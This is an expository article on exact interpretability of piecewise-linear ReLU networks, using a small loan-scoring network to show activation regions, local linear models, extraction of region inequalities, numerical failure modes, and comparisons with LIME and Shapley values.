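# Exact explanations from piecewise-linear neural networks: local linear models, distances to region boundaries and counterfactuals

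## Networks whose decision logic can be written down exactly

A neural network is a function that takes a list of inputs, such as the details of a loan application or the pixels of a photograph, passes them through a series of layers, and returns one or more scores used to make a decision. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds constants called biases, and usually applies a simple nonlinear function to each result. Training sets the weights and biases, which then stay fixed. Most networks have thousands of these numbers or more, and nobody can tell by looking at them why one application passed and another failed, so neural networks are often called black boxes.

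Piecewise-linear networks are a large family of neural networks whose nonlinear function consists of straight pieces. As a result, the input space divides into finitely many regions, and inside each region the network computes one linear function (strictly an affine one: a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant). Anyone who has the weights can write down the formula behind a given decision and the exact set of inputs to which it applies, and can check both by ordinary arithmetic.

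Most explanation methods are not exact. LIME, one of the best known, fits a simple model to the network's outputs at points scattered around the input, and the fit may be poor. Chu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks*, compared LIME with the exact formulas on two image tasks, using 600 test images from each. The formulas reproduced the network's output on every image. LIME's predictions differed from the output, by a wide margin on the harder task, and some fell outside the 0 to 1 range of valid probabilities.

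### Patterns, regions and two kinds of boundary

The usual piecewise-linear activation function is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), ReLU(z) = max(0, z). When its input z is positive, the unit is on and outputs z; otherwise it is off and outputs zero. The activation pattern of a network input lists the on/off state of every hidden unit, meaning every unit between the inputs and the final score. A region is the set of all network inputs that share one activation pattern.

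A network with two inputs and three hidden units is small enough to work through by hand. Suppose a lender approves an application when the score is above 0:

- h1 = ReLU(x1)
- h2 = ReLU(x2 − 2)
- u = ReLU(h1 + 3·h2 − 0.25)
- score = u − 2.75

For an applicant at (1, 1.5), h1 is 1, and h2 is 0 because 1.5 − 2 is negative. The unit u receives 1 + 0 − 0.25 = 0.75 and outputs it unchanged, so the score is 0.75 − 2.75 = −2 and the lender refuses. The pattern is on, off, on in the order h1, h2, u, or 101.

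With x1 plotted to the right and x2 upwards, h1 switches on at the vertical line x1 = 0 and h2 at the horizontal line x2 = 2. These lines cut the plane into four quarters that meet at (0, 2). The input of u follows a different formula in each quarter, so the line where u switches bends. It runs up along x1 = 0.25 to (0.25, 2), slopes up and to the left as far as (0, 2.083), and continues left along x2 = 2.083 (exactly 25/12). It never enters the lower left quarter, where h1 and h2 are both off and u always receives −0.25, so u stays off. Of the eight conceivable on/off patterns of the three units, only 001 never occurs.

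| Pattern (h1, h2, u) | Where it holds | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | x1 ≤ 0 and x2 ≤ 2 | −2.75 |
| 100 | 0 < x1 ≤ 0.25 and x2 ≤ 2 | −2.75 |
| 010 | x1 ≤ 0 and 2 < x2 ≤ 2.083 | −2.75 |
| 110 | x1 > 0, x2 > 2 and x1 + 3·x2 ≤ 6.25 | −2.75 |
| 101 | x1 > 0.25 and x2 ≤ 2 | x1 − 3 |
| 011 | x1 ≤ 0 and x2 > 2.083 | 3·x2 − 9 |
| 111 | x1 > 0, x2 > 2 and x1 + 3·x2 > 6.25 | x1 + 3·x2 − 9 |

Each formula in the last column is a local linear model whose weights and intercept reproduce the network's output exactly throughout one region. The applicant at (1, 1.5) is in region 101, where the formula gives 1 − 3 = −2, the same result as the full calculation.

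Region boundaries are the lines where some hidden unit switches, while the decision boundary is the line where the score equals 0 and the lender's answer changes. In this network, the decision boundary runs up along x1 = 3 to (3, 2), slopes up and to the left to (0, 3), and then runs left along x2 = 3. Approved applicants are above it and to its right. It passes through the interiors of three regions and meets the region boundaries only at its two corners. An applicant can therefore cross a region boundary and keep the same decision. For example, a step across x1 = 0 low in the plane changes the pattern from 000 to 100 but leaves even the formula unchanged. An applicant can also go from refusal to approval without leaving region 101.

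The network has seven regions but only four distinct formulas, and authors differ on which number to report. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, found six non-equivalent definitions of "linear region" in the literature. Two of them are based on activation patterns and give seven regions here. The others depend only on the function the network computes and give four. The activation pattern is more convenient for explaining single decisions because one run of the network is enough to find it, but some of the resulting boundaries separate two regions with the same formula.

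Papers also differ on a smaller point, whether a unit whose input is exactly zero counts as on or off. Sudjianto, Knauth and colleagues (2020), in *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks*, define it as on, whereas Stargalla and colleagues treat it as off. The unit outputs zero either way, but two programs may correctly report different patterns for a network input that lies on a boundary.

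### Why depth does not spoil it

In a larger network, holding an input's activation pattern fixed means that each first-layer unit either always passes on its weighted sum or always returns zero. Both are linear functions of the input. The second layer forms weighted sums of these functions, which are also linear, and the same reasoning applies to each later layer up to the score. Multiplying out the weights layer by layer gives the local linear model.

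The same reasoning gives the shape of the region. With the earlier layers' states fixed, the input to each unit is a linear function of x, so the condition that the unit be on (or off) is a linear inequality in x. A region is the set of points that satisfy all these inequalities. It therefore has flat faces and is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Chu and colleagues proved this for activation functions with any number of straight pieces, using two inequalities per unit, one for each end of the piece in use. A ReLU needs only one. Much of the literature calls the regions polytopes, which strictly means bounded shapes, but six of the seven regions in the example are unbounded, all except the small triangle 110.

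*Batch Normalization Explained* (2022) describes how each added layer subdivides the regions that the earlier layers made. This is why the switching line of u bends where it crosses the lines of h1 and h2. The number of conceivable patterns doubles with every ReLU unit, but the number that occur can be far smaller. Sudjianto and colleagues found 22 of the 64 conceivable patterns in a toy network with two inputs and hidden layers of two and four units.

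Data points occupy even fewer regions. Chu and colleagues trained a network with 22 hidden units, and therefore about 4.2 million conceivable patterns, but its 20,000 training points fell into 266 regions. A region that contains at least one data point is called inhabited.

Stargalla and colleagues proved that, unless a widely believed conjecture fails, no polynomial-time method can count a network's regions exactly, even for networks with a single hidden layer. Explaining one decision does not require this count, because running the network once on the input identifies the region the input lies in.

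### Which networks qualify

In *Mad Max*, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2018) proved that networks composed of the standard building blocks are piecewise linear. Fully connected layers, convolutions and average pooling are all linear. A convolution slides the same small set of weights across an image, which is equivalent to multiplying the image by one large matrix with repeated entries. Average pooling replaces a patch of values with their mean. Skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, preserve linearity because the sum of two linear functions is linear.

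Several nonlinear units can replace ReLU. The leaky ReLU multiplies negative inputs by a small slope instead of returning zero, and the absolute value flips their sign. In both, as in ReLU, the sign of the input determines which linear piece applies. A maxout unit outputs the largest of several linear functions, and ReLU is the special case with two functions, one of which is always zero. Max-pooling keeps the largest value in a patch.

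For maxout and max-pooling, the pattern has to record which value is largest instead of whether a unit is on or off. The conditions are still linear inequalities, because the largest value must be at least as large as each of the others. *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (Monke, Fresz and colleagues, 2025) compares every pair of values in a patch. This takes six comparisons for a patch of four, although the three that involve the largest value are enough to determine the output. The full ranking divides the input space more finely without changing any formula. The paper also extends the construction to recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step, by giving each unit one state per time step.

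During training, a batch normalisation layer rescales each value by the mean and spread of the current batch of examples, so the output for one input depends on the other examples in the batch. At inference, when the trained network is in use, the layer applies a stored mean and spread, so it only multiplies each value by one constant and adds another. *Large Scale Neural Architecture Search with Polyharmonic Splines* (2020) distinguishes these modes and counts batch normalisation among the operations that keep a network piecewise linear. A formula extracted while the software is still in training mode describes a different function from the one the network computes at inference.

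Networks whose hidden units have curved activation functions, such as the sigmoid and the hyperbolic tangent, do not qualify. Neither do most language models, because they use attention layers and smooth activations. Balestriero and Baraniuk showed that many short straight pieces can approximate a curve as closely as one likes, but the resulting description is exact only for the approximation. Monke and colleagues also warn that using more pieces per unit makes their decision trees grow exponentially.

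Classifiers usually end with a curved function, either a sigmoid (for two classes) or a softmax (for several), which turns scores into probabilities. Both functions preserve order, so the class with the largest score also has the largest probability, and the decision depends on the scores alone. Within a region, two classes tie along a flat surface where their linear scores are equal. Chu and colleagues accordingly write the network in each region as a linear classifier inside a softmax.

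Suppose the lender's network ended in a sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−score)). The applicant's score of −2 would become a probability of 0.12, and "score above 0" would become "probability above 0.5". A stricter lender who required a probability of 0.8 would move the score threshold to about 1.39, and everything in the table would still hold. However, the probability is not linear, so an explanation in terms of weights should use the score. Raising x1 from 1 to 2 lifts the score by 1 and the probability from 0.12 to 0.27, while raising it from 2 to 3 also lifts the score by 1 but lifts the probability from 0.27 to 0.5.

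### What one can ask of an exact description

The person who receives a decision, or has to defend it, can use such a description to find out which rule produced the answer, where that rule applies, and what change to the input would have led to a different answer. For the applicant at (1, 1.5), the rule is "score = x1 − 3", and it applies as long as x1 is above 0.25 and x2 is at most 2. Moving to (3.1, 1.5), where the score is 0.1, would change the answer, though nothing so far establishes that this is the smallest such change.

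Monke and colleagues give a longer list in the paper that introduced RENTT, a method for turning a network into an equivalent decision tree. They name four types of explanation that an exact description makes possible:

- counterfactuals, which say what would have to change in the input for a different outcome, within the same region or across regions;
- robustness, by which they mean how close a decision lies to the next activation pattern;
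- pictures of the regions, to show which inputs the network treats alike;
- local linear models, as readable decision rules or as surrogates (simpler models that take the network's place).

They leave the derivation of all four "for future work" and turn to scores of feature importance. The list is a good outline of the subject, but not a list of open problems. Seven years earlier, Chu and colleagues had derived the local linear models in closed form, along with the inequalities that bound each region. Sudjianto and colleagues derived the models again for ReLU networks and built a software toolkit, Aletheia, around them. *SplineCam* (2023) computes exact pictures of regions and decision boundaries.

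The entry on robustness also needs to be split in two, because it covers two different distances. The boundary distance runs from an input to the nearest region boundary and measures how far the current formula is sure to hold in every direction. The decision distance, from the input to the nearest point on the decision boundary, measures how much the input must change to alter the answer. The example showed that an input can cross a region boundary without changing the decision, so a short boundary distance does not by itself make a decision fragile.

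### Exact about the model

Chu and colleagues call an interpretation exact when it is mathematically equivalent to the network. In software this means agreement up to rounding error, which anyone can test by running both on the same inputs. Exactness concerns only the network. Monke and colleagues note that an explanation can be correct about the model and still differ from what the data would lead one to expect, especially when the model fits imperfectly or has so many inputs that quite different networks fit equally well.

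When a network has learned its task almost perfectly, an exact description of the network also closely describes the task. Monke and colleagues trained a small network on the function y = |x|, and its local linear models had slope −1 to the left of zero and +1 to the right, just as the function does. The network that Chu and colleagues used to classify images of coats and pullovers is more typical. It classified about 87% of the test images correctly, which leaves close to 800 errors among 6,000 images. For each error, the method returns the exact formula that the network used to reach the wrong answer.

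Similarly, the weight of x2 is zero in the loan applicant's region, 101, so small changes to x2 would not have moved the score. This is a property of the network. If x2 stands for years in employment, the lender would still need repayment records to find out whether steady work helps people repay their loans.

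## Extracting the linear model and the region of one input

Extraction needs only the trained network and one input. It uses no training data and no sampling, and it has four steps:

1. Run the input forward through the network and keep the value that enters each hidden unit.
2. Record the activation pattern, with 1 for each positive value and 0 for the rest.
3. Multiply the weight matrices layer by layer, leaving out the units that are off, and carry the biases along.
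4. Write one inequality for each hidden unit, which holds as long as the unit keeps its present state.

### The recursion

Let Wₖ be the weight matrix of layer k, bₖ its biases, and Sₖ its mask, a square matrix with the layer's part of the activation pattern on the diagonal and zeros everywhere else. Multiplying by Sₖ keeps the values of the units that are on and sets the others to zero, exactly as the ReLUs do for this input. The values that enter layer k are therefore a linear function of the network input x. Call it Vₖx + aₖ. Each layer's function follows from the one before:

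- V₁ = W₁ and a₁ = b₁
- Vₖ = Wₖ Sₖ₋₁ Vₖ₋₁ and aₖ = Wₖ Sₖ₋₁ aₖ₋₁ + bₖ

The final layer computes the score and has no ReLU, so its V and a are the weights and intercept of the local linear model. Croce and Hein (2018), in *A randomized gradient-free attack on ReLU networks*, use the recursion in this form to search for small image changes that fool a classifier. The version by Chu and colleagues covers any piecewise-linear activation function. In that version, the diagonal holds the slope of the piece in use (for example, 0.01 for a leaky ReLU with negative input), and that piece's constant is added to the bias.

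In the loan network, h1 receives x1 and h2 receives x2 − 2. For the applicant at (1, 1.5), h1 is on and h2 is off, so the mask sets h2 to zero before the next layer applies its weights of 1 and 3. The input of u is then 1·x1 + 0·(x2 − 2) − 0.25, or x1 − 0.25. Since u is on, the score is this value minus 2.75, or x1 − 3.

| Unit | Input as a function of x | Value at (1, 1.5) | State | Inequality |
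|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | x1 | 1 | on | x1 ≥ 0 |
| h2 | x2 − 2 | −0.5 | off | x2 ≤ 2 |
| u | x1 − 0.25 | 0.75 | on | x1 ≥ 0.25 |
| score | x1 − 3 | −2 | | |

The local linear model is x1 − 3. Its region is defined by x1 ≥ 0.25 and x2 ≤ 2. The condition x1 ≥ 0 is redundant because x1 ≥ 0.25 implies it. The inequalities include the boundary, where a unit's input is zero. This does not affect the score because the network is continuous, so the formulas on the two sides agree there. At x1 = 0.25, both give −2.75.

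### Why the weights equal the input gradient

The gradient of the score lists how fast the score changes with each input feature. For a linear function, these rates are the weights. The network is linear inside a region, so its gradient is the same at every interior point and equals the weights of the local linear model.

One backward pass of automatic differentiation, which deep learning libraries use to compute gradients, can replace the third step. It multiplies the same matrices as the recursion but starts from the output. It also applies the same masks, because the slope of a ReLU is 1 when it is on and 0 when it is off. For the applicant, the pass returns the gradient (1, 0). The intercept is the output minus the gradient's dot product with the input, so it is −2 − (1·1 + 0·1.5) = −3.

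The gradient has to be that of the score, not of a probability computed from it. If the lender's network ended in a sigmoid, the gradient of the probability at this point would be (0.105, 0), because the sigmoid's slope there is 0.105.

### Chu and colleagues' equivalence theorem

Chu and colleagues' method, OpenBox, combines the recursion with their theorem that every region is a convex polytope. The whole network is therefore equivalent to a finite list of linear classifiers, each paired with the polytope where it applies. Every input lies in exactly one polytope, and the classifier for that polytope gives the network's output.

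Any point that satisfies all the inequalities has the applicant's pattern. The proof goes layer by layer, because the formulas for later layers assume the states of earlier units. The inequality for u, for example, comes from a formula that assumes h1 is on and h2 is off. The inputs to the first-layer units are linear functions of x everywhere, so a point that satisfies the first-layer inequalities has the same first-layer states as the applicant. The second-layer formulas are therefore correct at that point, so their inequalities determine its second-layer states, and so on to the last hidden layer. Conversely, any point with the applicant's pattern satisfies all the inequalities.

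The inequalities of later layers are therefore meaningful only in combination with those of earlier layers. For example, the rule "u is on when x1 ≥ 0.25" holds in this region's part of the plane but not elsewhere. At (−1, 3), x1 is far below 0.25, but u is on because it receives input from h2.

### Removing redundant inequalities

An inequality is redundant if deleting it leaves the region unchanged. Redundancy is easy to see with three inequalities, but with hundreds, testing each one requires solving a linear program, an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints.

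*Empirical Studies on the Properties of Linear Regions in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) tests whether an inequality is redundant by writing every inequality as "expression ≥ 0" and minimizing the tested inequality's expression while all the others hold. During the minimization, the tested inequality is loosened to "expression ≥ −1", which keeps the minimum from falling to minus infinity. If the minimum is 0 or more, the other inequalities already enforce the tested one, so it can be removed. Gaines and Bi (2026), in *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks*, also loosen the tested inequality, giving protection against rounding errors as their reason.

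For x1 ≥ 0, the program minimises x1 subject to x1 ≥ 0.25, x2 ≤ 2 and x1 ≥ −1. The minimum is 0.25, so the inequality is redundant. For x2 ≤ 2, it minimises 2 − x2, and only the loosened inequality bounds x2 from above. The minimum is −1, so the inequality stays.

*Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) uses a different test, which reverses the inequality and checks whether any point satisfies the new set. Reversing x1 ≥ 0 gives x1 ≤ 0, which contradicts x1 ≥ 0.25, so the original is redundant. This test misses duplicates. If two units impose the same condition, points on the shared face still satisfy the set after one is reversed, so the test keeps both. The minimisation test marks each duplicate as redundant while the other is present, so a program that tests every inequality against the full list and then deletes all the redundant ones together would lose the condition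 and report too large a region. It has to delete each redundant inequality before testing the next. *ReLU Neural Networks, Polyhedral Decompositions, and Persistent Homology* (2023) notes that only one smallest set of inequalities describes a region of full dimension, so the result is unique for such a region.

Some inequalities need no linear program. If every path from the inputs to a unit passes through an earlier unit that is off, the later unit's input is constant and its inequality does not contain x. This happens to u in region 000, where its condition is −0.25 ≤ 0. Known input ranges can eliminate other inequalities. Jordan, Lewis and Dimakis (2019), in *Provable Certificates for Adversarial Examples*, first check whether the surface on which a unit switches meets the box of valid inputs. The check takes one pass over the inputs, setting each to the end of its range that brings the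 unit closest to switching. If the unit cannot switch inside the box, its inequality can be ignored for all valid inputs.

The number of inequalities needed to define a region depends mainly on the number of inputs. Gaines and Bi proved that, for almost all weights of a fully connected ReLU network with d inputs, regions have at most 2d faces on average, however wide or deep the network is. In a house-price network with 8 inputs and 128 hidden units, a region therefore needs at most 16 of its 128 inequalities on average. Regions that contained training data tended to have more than 2d faces, so the inputs people ask about will probably need somewhat more inequalities.

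The bound is of little help for images, because with 784 pixels it permits 1,568 faces, more than the number of hidden units in many small networks. Gaines and Bi also proved that every region has at least as many faces as the smaller of the number of inputs and the number of first-layer units. In a network with 784 inputs and two hidden layers of 256 units, describing any region therefore takes at least 256 of the 512 inequalities.

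Special training can bring the number of inequalities below this minimum. Chu and colleagues trained an image network with ten hidden units to have sparse, non-negative weights, and only two inequalities remained for the region that held 7,988 of its 8,000 training images. The theorem covers almost all weights, but not these. Restricting the pixels to valid values can remove further inequalities. For example, a first-layer unit with non-negative weights and a positive bias never switches off if the pixels are non-negative.

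Removing redundant inequalities is worth the extra computation when a person needs to read the region or a program will solve many more problems inside it. It also identifies the neighbouring regions. Jordan and colleagues proved that, barring coincidences among the weights, crossing one face switches exactly one unit. From the applicant's region, crossing x1 = 0.25 turns u off and leads to region 100, while crossing x2 = 2 turns h2 on and leads to region 111.

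Other tasks do not require removing redundant inequalities. Running the network on two applicants and comparing their activation patterns shows whether they fall under the same formula. Redundant inequalities also do not change the nearest boundary or the answer to an optimisation inside the region, though they add computation. In high dimension, *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Simple Polytopes* (2023) uses probabilistic methods to find as many of the necessary inequalities as possible. This is good enough for estimating how many faces a region has, but unsafe for defining the region, because missing even one necessary inequality makes it too large.

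### What extraction costs

Finding the region takes more work than finding the formula for the score. A backward pass from the score gives the formula and takes about as much computation as a forward pass, but the region requires the weights and intercept of every hidden unit's input. For a fully connected network whose pattern is known, Chu and colleagues count (units in this layer) × (units in the next layer) × (d + 1) multiplications to go from one layer to the next, where d is the number of network inputs. The first layer needs none because its weights already refer to the inputs.

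Their count is 15,700 multiplications for an image network with 784 inputs, hidden layers of 8 and 2 units, and two outputs. For a network with 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 256 units and ten outputs, it is about 53 million, roughly 200 times the 268,800 of a forward pass. Croce and Hein describe the overhead as slight, which is fair for the score's formula but not for the complete list of inequalities. Both computations are still small for a computer. The redundancy test takes the most computation, since the larger network would need up to 512 linear programs with 784 variables each.

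Convolutional networks obey the same recursion, but writing out their matrices in full takes too much memory. A layer that turns 64 channels of 32 by 32 values into 64 more, using 3 by 3 filters, has 36,864 weights. As a full matrix it would have about 4.3 billion entries, nearly all of them zero or repeated, and would fill 17 gigabytes at 32-bit precision.

The practical method is to freeze the masks (and, for max-pooling, the positions of the winners) and run the library's ordinary convolutions. The frozen network is one linear function, so a blank image returns the intercepts of all units at once. An image with one input value set to 1 returns that input's weights after the intercepts are subtracted. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 input values and needs 3,073 passes, the same d + 1 as in the fully connected count. Storage is a tighter limit than the number of passes, because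 the inequalities for the 65,536 units of that one layer hold about 200 million weights, or 0.8 gigabytes. If only the score's formula is needed, the backward pass is enough.

### Checking an extraction

The simplest check is to evaluate the extracted formula at the input and compare the result with the network's score. This catches gross mistakes in the recursion. A common mistake is to mask the weights but not the biases, so the −2 bias of the inactive h2 still contributes to the formula. The formula would then be x1 − 9, which gives the applicant −8 instead of −2.

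If the intercept was computed by subtraction, this check does not test the weights, because the formula matches the network at that input whatever the weights are. A second point in the same region does test them. At (2, 0) the formula gives −1, and the network, with h1 = 2, h2 = 0 and u = 1.75, also gives −1. The second point should differ from the first in every coordinate, since comparing (1, 1.5) with (2, 1.5) would not reveal a wrong weight on x2. For long inputs, a small random step in all directions at once is enough, provided that the pattern stays the same.

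Automatic differentiation provides an independent check on weights computed by the recursion, and the two results should agree up to rounding error. If the weights are all too small by the same factor, someone probably differentiated the probability instead of the logit.

The region needs a separate test, because a correct formula can come with a wrong list of inequalities. This can be done by running the network at a point just across the boundary of each remaining inequality. At (0.2, 1.5), u has switched off, and at (1, 2.1), h2 has switched on, as the list implies.

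### How extractions fail

When a unit's input is zero, the network input lies on a region boundary and has more than one correct description. For an applicant at (1, 2), the input to h2 is zero. The formula is x1 − 3 with h2 off and x1 + 3·x2 − 9 with h2 on. Both give −2, but x2 has no weight in the first and three times the weight of x1 in the second. An explanation should report both formulas and the side of the boundary on which each applies.

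The main deep learning libraries, PyTorch, TensorFlow and JAX, set the slope of a ReLU to 0 without warning when its input is exactly zero, so their gradients treat the unit as off. A program that counts it as on, as Sudjianto and colleagues do, will return weights that differ from the gradient.

The list of inequalities can also be wrong when a unit's input is exactly zero. Croce and Hein orient each inequality by multiplying it by the sign of the unit's input. The sign of zero is zero, so the inequality becomes 0 ≥ 0 and no longer constrains the region. For the applicant at (1, 2), the region would lose its limit on x2 and wrongly include (1, 3), where the formula x1 − 3 gives −2 but the network gives 1.

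When the inputs to several units are exactly zero, the gradient that automatic differentiation returns may not match the slope in any region. For example, a network can compute |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). At x = 0, both units have input zero, and automatic differentiation treats both as off and returns a slope of 0. The true slope is −1 to the left and +1 to the right, and both units are off only at x = 0.

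In exact arithmetic, boundary points make up a vanishing share of the input space and play no role in practice, so Croce and Hein set them aside. Bertoin, Gerchinovitz and colleagues (2021) found in *Numerical influence of ReLU'(0) on backpropagation* that these points occur more often in computer calculations. They trained a network on handwritten digits twice, with the same starting weights and batches, and changed only the slope assigned to a ReLU at zero. The two runs were identical until step 65, when the input to one hidden unit was computed as exactly zero.

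They then drew 1,000 random sets of weights for a network with three hidden layers of 256 units and ran each over the whole digit data set. The choice of slope changed at least one gradient for 40% of the sets at 32-bit precision, all of them at 16-bit and none at 64-bit. The risk for one explanation is much lower, because these were gradients with respect to the weights, over many thousands of images. The risk rises when inputs are whole numbers or mostly zeros. For example, in a network without biases, a blank image puts every first-layer unit at zero.

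Rounding also causes errors near a boundary. If a unit's true input is 0.00000001, two programs that add the same numbers in a different order may compute different signs for it. The score hardly changes, but the extracted weights may change a lot. The remedy is to list the units whose inputs are very close to zero and repeat the extraction at 64 bits. Bertoin and colleagues point out that PyTorch works at 32 bits by default and the numerical library NumPy at 64, so an extraction in one can differ from a network running in the other. Repeating the extraction at higher precision also helps distinguish rounding errors from programming errors, because only the discrepancies due to rounding shrink.

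If batch normalisation is left in training mode, an input's score changes when the other inputs in its batch change, which makes the mistake easy to detect. A forward pass in this mode usually also updates the stored means and variances, which changes the network being studied, so it is safest to reload the saved weights. In inference mode, a normalisation layer that comes directly after a linear layer can be merged into it. If the normalisation layer multiplies by c and adds e, the linear layer's weights W become cW and its biases b become cb + e.

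The checks above are least likely to catch errors in input scaling. Most pipelines subtract a mean from each input and divide by a standard deviation before passing it to the network. If x1 is income scaled with a mean of 40,000 and a standard deviation of 10,000, the formula x1 − 3 is correct and passes every check in scaled units, but an applicant who reads x1 as actual income will be badly misled. Undoing the scaling requires dividing each weight by the standard deviation of its input, then subtracting each new weight times the input's mean from the intercept. The score becomes income/10,000 − 7, and the condition x1 ≥ 0.25 becomes an income of at least 42,500. The applicant at x1 = 1 earns 50,000 and still scores −2. Putting a raw database record into the final formula will expose a missing conversion.

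### How closely Re3 reproduces predictions

Barua, Ahmed and Begum (2026) implement this method in Re3 (ReLU Region Reasoning), described in *Mechanistic Interpretability of ReLU Neural Networks Through Piecewise-Affine Mapping*. Re3 records the masks for one input, multiplies out the matrices as above and derives feature contributions from the result. They tested it on five tabular data sets, ranging from 150 flowers to 253,680 health survey records, with networks of one to three hidden layers and at most 28 hidden units.

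OpenBox, by Chu and colleagues, goes through the data and computes a formula only when an input brings a new pattern. The Re3 paper wrongly describes it as having to enumerate all regions, and presents Re3 as needing less computation. The experiments with Re3 show why a stored collection of formulas is not enough. In the largest network for a spam data set, the test emails fell into 507 regions, and 235 of these contained no training email, so their formulas had to be newly extracted.

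Barua and colleagues claim that Re3 replicates individual predictions "without error". The algebra supports this, because a correct implementation can differ from the network only by rounding. Their empirical evidence is weaker. They report that Re3's classification accuracy matches the network's, but the main text does not give the largest difference between their scores. Equal accuracy does not establish equal predictions, because two classifiers that are each right on 90% of inputs can disagree on as many as 20%. Even if all the labels matched, the weights could still be wrong. Reporting the largest score difference over all test inputs, with the precision of the arithmetic, would test the claim directly.

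They also repeated their explanations 50 times with different random seeds, on 15 test inputs per data set. Re3 ranked the features identically every time, a correlation of 1, while LIME's rankings had average correlations between 0.09 and 0.73 across the five data sets. This repeatability helps anyone who has to defend an explanation more than once, but it doesn't show that the explanation is correct, because a faulty formula with no randomness would also score 1.

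For convolutional networks, Barua and colleagues applied Re3 only to the fully connected layers at the end and treated the convolutions as fixed preprocessing. The resulting formulas are exact, but their variables are 128 intermediate features that have no obvious meaning to a person looking at the image. If the convolutional part is piecewise linear, the recursion can continue through it to the pixels.

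## Using the local linear model as a decision rule

An extraction yields a formula for the score and a list of inequalities, which together form a rule that a person can read. For the applicant at (1, 1.5), the formula is x1 − 3, and the lender approves scores above 0. So if x1 ≥ 0.25 and x2 ≤ 2, the lender approves exactly when x1 exceeds 3.

The rule covers everyone in the region, so an auditor can check that all past applicants with pattern 101 faced the same threshold. Some rules have no threshold. In region 110 the score is always −2.75, so the rule is to refuse every applicant. As Chu and colleagues point out, a region that the decision boundary does not cross contains only one class.

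With several classes, the rule for predicting class A has one inequality for each rival class. The weights in each inequality are A's weights minus the rival's, so reading A's weights alone can mislead. For example, if income has weight 2 in A's score and 3 in B's, more income raises A's score but moves the decision towards B.

### Effect, contribution and intercept

Monke and colleagues distinguish two meanings of "feature importance." A feature's effect is its weight, the change in the score per unit of the feature. Its contribution is the weight times the feature's value. For the applicant, the effects are 1 for x1 and 0 for x2, and the contributions are 1·1 = 1 and 0·1.5 = 0. Adding the contributions to the intercept of −3 gives the score of −2.

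Everyone in a region shares the same effects, but contributions vary from person to person. For an applicant at (2.5, 1.5), x1 has the same effect of 1 and a contribution of 2.5. The effect predicts how changing x1 would alter the score, as long as the change stays inside the region, whereas contributions only divide up the applicant's current score.

Contributions also depend on where a feature's zero is set. Suppose again that x1 is income minus 40,000, divided by 10,000. In raw units the formula is income/10,000 − 7, so the applicant's income of 50,000 contributes 5 and the intercept is −7. In scaled units the same income contributes 1 and the intercept is −3. The network and the applicant's score are the same in both cases, and so is the effect of income, one point per 10,000.

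The contributions differ because each one is measured relative to a feature value of zero, which means no income on the raw scale and an income of 40,000 on the other. The intercept is the formula's value when every feature is zero. The network's score at that input can differ from the intercept, because the input may lie outside the region where the formula holds. Here the intercept is −3 and the network's score at (0, 0) is −2.75.

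The intercept doesn't belong to any feature, so dividing it among the features would be arbitrary. An explanation can list it separately or absorb it into the threshold, as the rule "x1 exceeds 3" does. It can also compare the applicant with a reference applicant in the same region, so that the intercept cancels. For example, the applicant at (1, 1.5) has an x1 value 3 units below that of an applicant at (4, 1), who scores 1. This lowers the score by 3 points, and the difference in x2 doesn't affect it.

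### A surrogate fitted to samples

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) usually fits a linear model to its samples, giving more weight to samples close to the input. The fitted coefficients are the explanation. Because LIME needs only the network's outputs, it also works for networks that are not piecewise linear.

A stripped-down version with four equally weighted samples shows what can go wrong. Moving both coordinates of (1, 1.5) by one unit up or down gives four points:

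- (0, 0.5), with score −2.75
- (0, 2.5), with score −1.5
- (2, 0.5), with score −1
- (2, 2.5), with score 0.5

The best linear fit is about 0.94·x1 + 0.69·x2 − 3.16. It predicts a score of −1.19 for the applicant, but the true score is −2. With steps of 0.4 instead of 1, all four points stay inside the region and the fit is exactly x1 − 3.

The result therefore depends on how widely the samples are spread, and without knowing the region, nobody can tell which spread is narrow enough. The wide fit gives the wrong score for the applicant and the wrong value for both weights at that point. However, it shows that x2 matters somewhere nearby, which the local formula leaves out.

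### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. In an explanation, the features are the members, and the amount to divide is the difference between the applicant's score and a baseline score. Starting from a baseline applicant, we switch the features to the actual applicant's values one at a time and record how much each switch changes the score. A feature's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders. The number of feature combinations doubles with each added feature, so SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), the best-known method of this kind, approximates the values. It usually takes its baseline from a sample of background data.

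The baseline here is the applicant at (1, 3), whom the lender approves with a score of 1. Both applicants have the same x1, so switching it doesn't change the score. Switching x2 from 3 to 1.5 lowers the score from 1 to −2, whichever feature is switched first. The Shapley values are therefore 0 for x1 and −3 for x2, while the local linear model attributes the score only to x1.

Both answers are correct because they address different questions. The Shapley values explain why this applicant scores 3 points less than the other one, and x2 is the only feature in which the two differ. The local linear model shows which feature changes the score from the applicant's current values. The −3 also spans two regions. The score falls by 3 points as x2 decreases from 3 to 2, then stays constant as x2 decreases from 2 to 1.5.

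With (4, 1) as the baseline, the Shapley values are −3 for x1 and 0 for x2. Each value equals the feature's effect times its difference from the baseline. The two methods agree whenever the baseline, the applicant and all mixtures of the two lie in one region.

| Explanation of the applicant at (1, 1.5) | x1 | x2 | Constant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local linear model, contributions | 1 | 0 | −3 | −2 |
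| Shapley values, baseline (1, 3) | 0 | −3 | 1 | −2 |
| Shapley values, baseline (4, 1) | −3 | 0 | 1 | −2 |
| Wide linear fit, contributions | 0.94 | 1.03 | −3.16 | −1.19 |

Anyone who reports Shapley values should therefore name the baseline, just as anyone who reports local weights should name the region.

### When a weight is zero

The main objection to using the local model as an explanation is that a zero weight can mislead. The zero weight of x2 applies only within the applicant's region, and someone with the same x1 and an x2 of 3 gets approval. An applicant who reads that x2 has zero weight may wrongly conclude that it plays no part in the lender's decisions.

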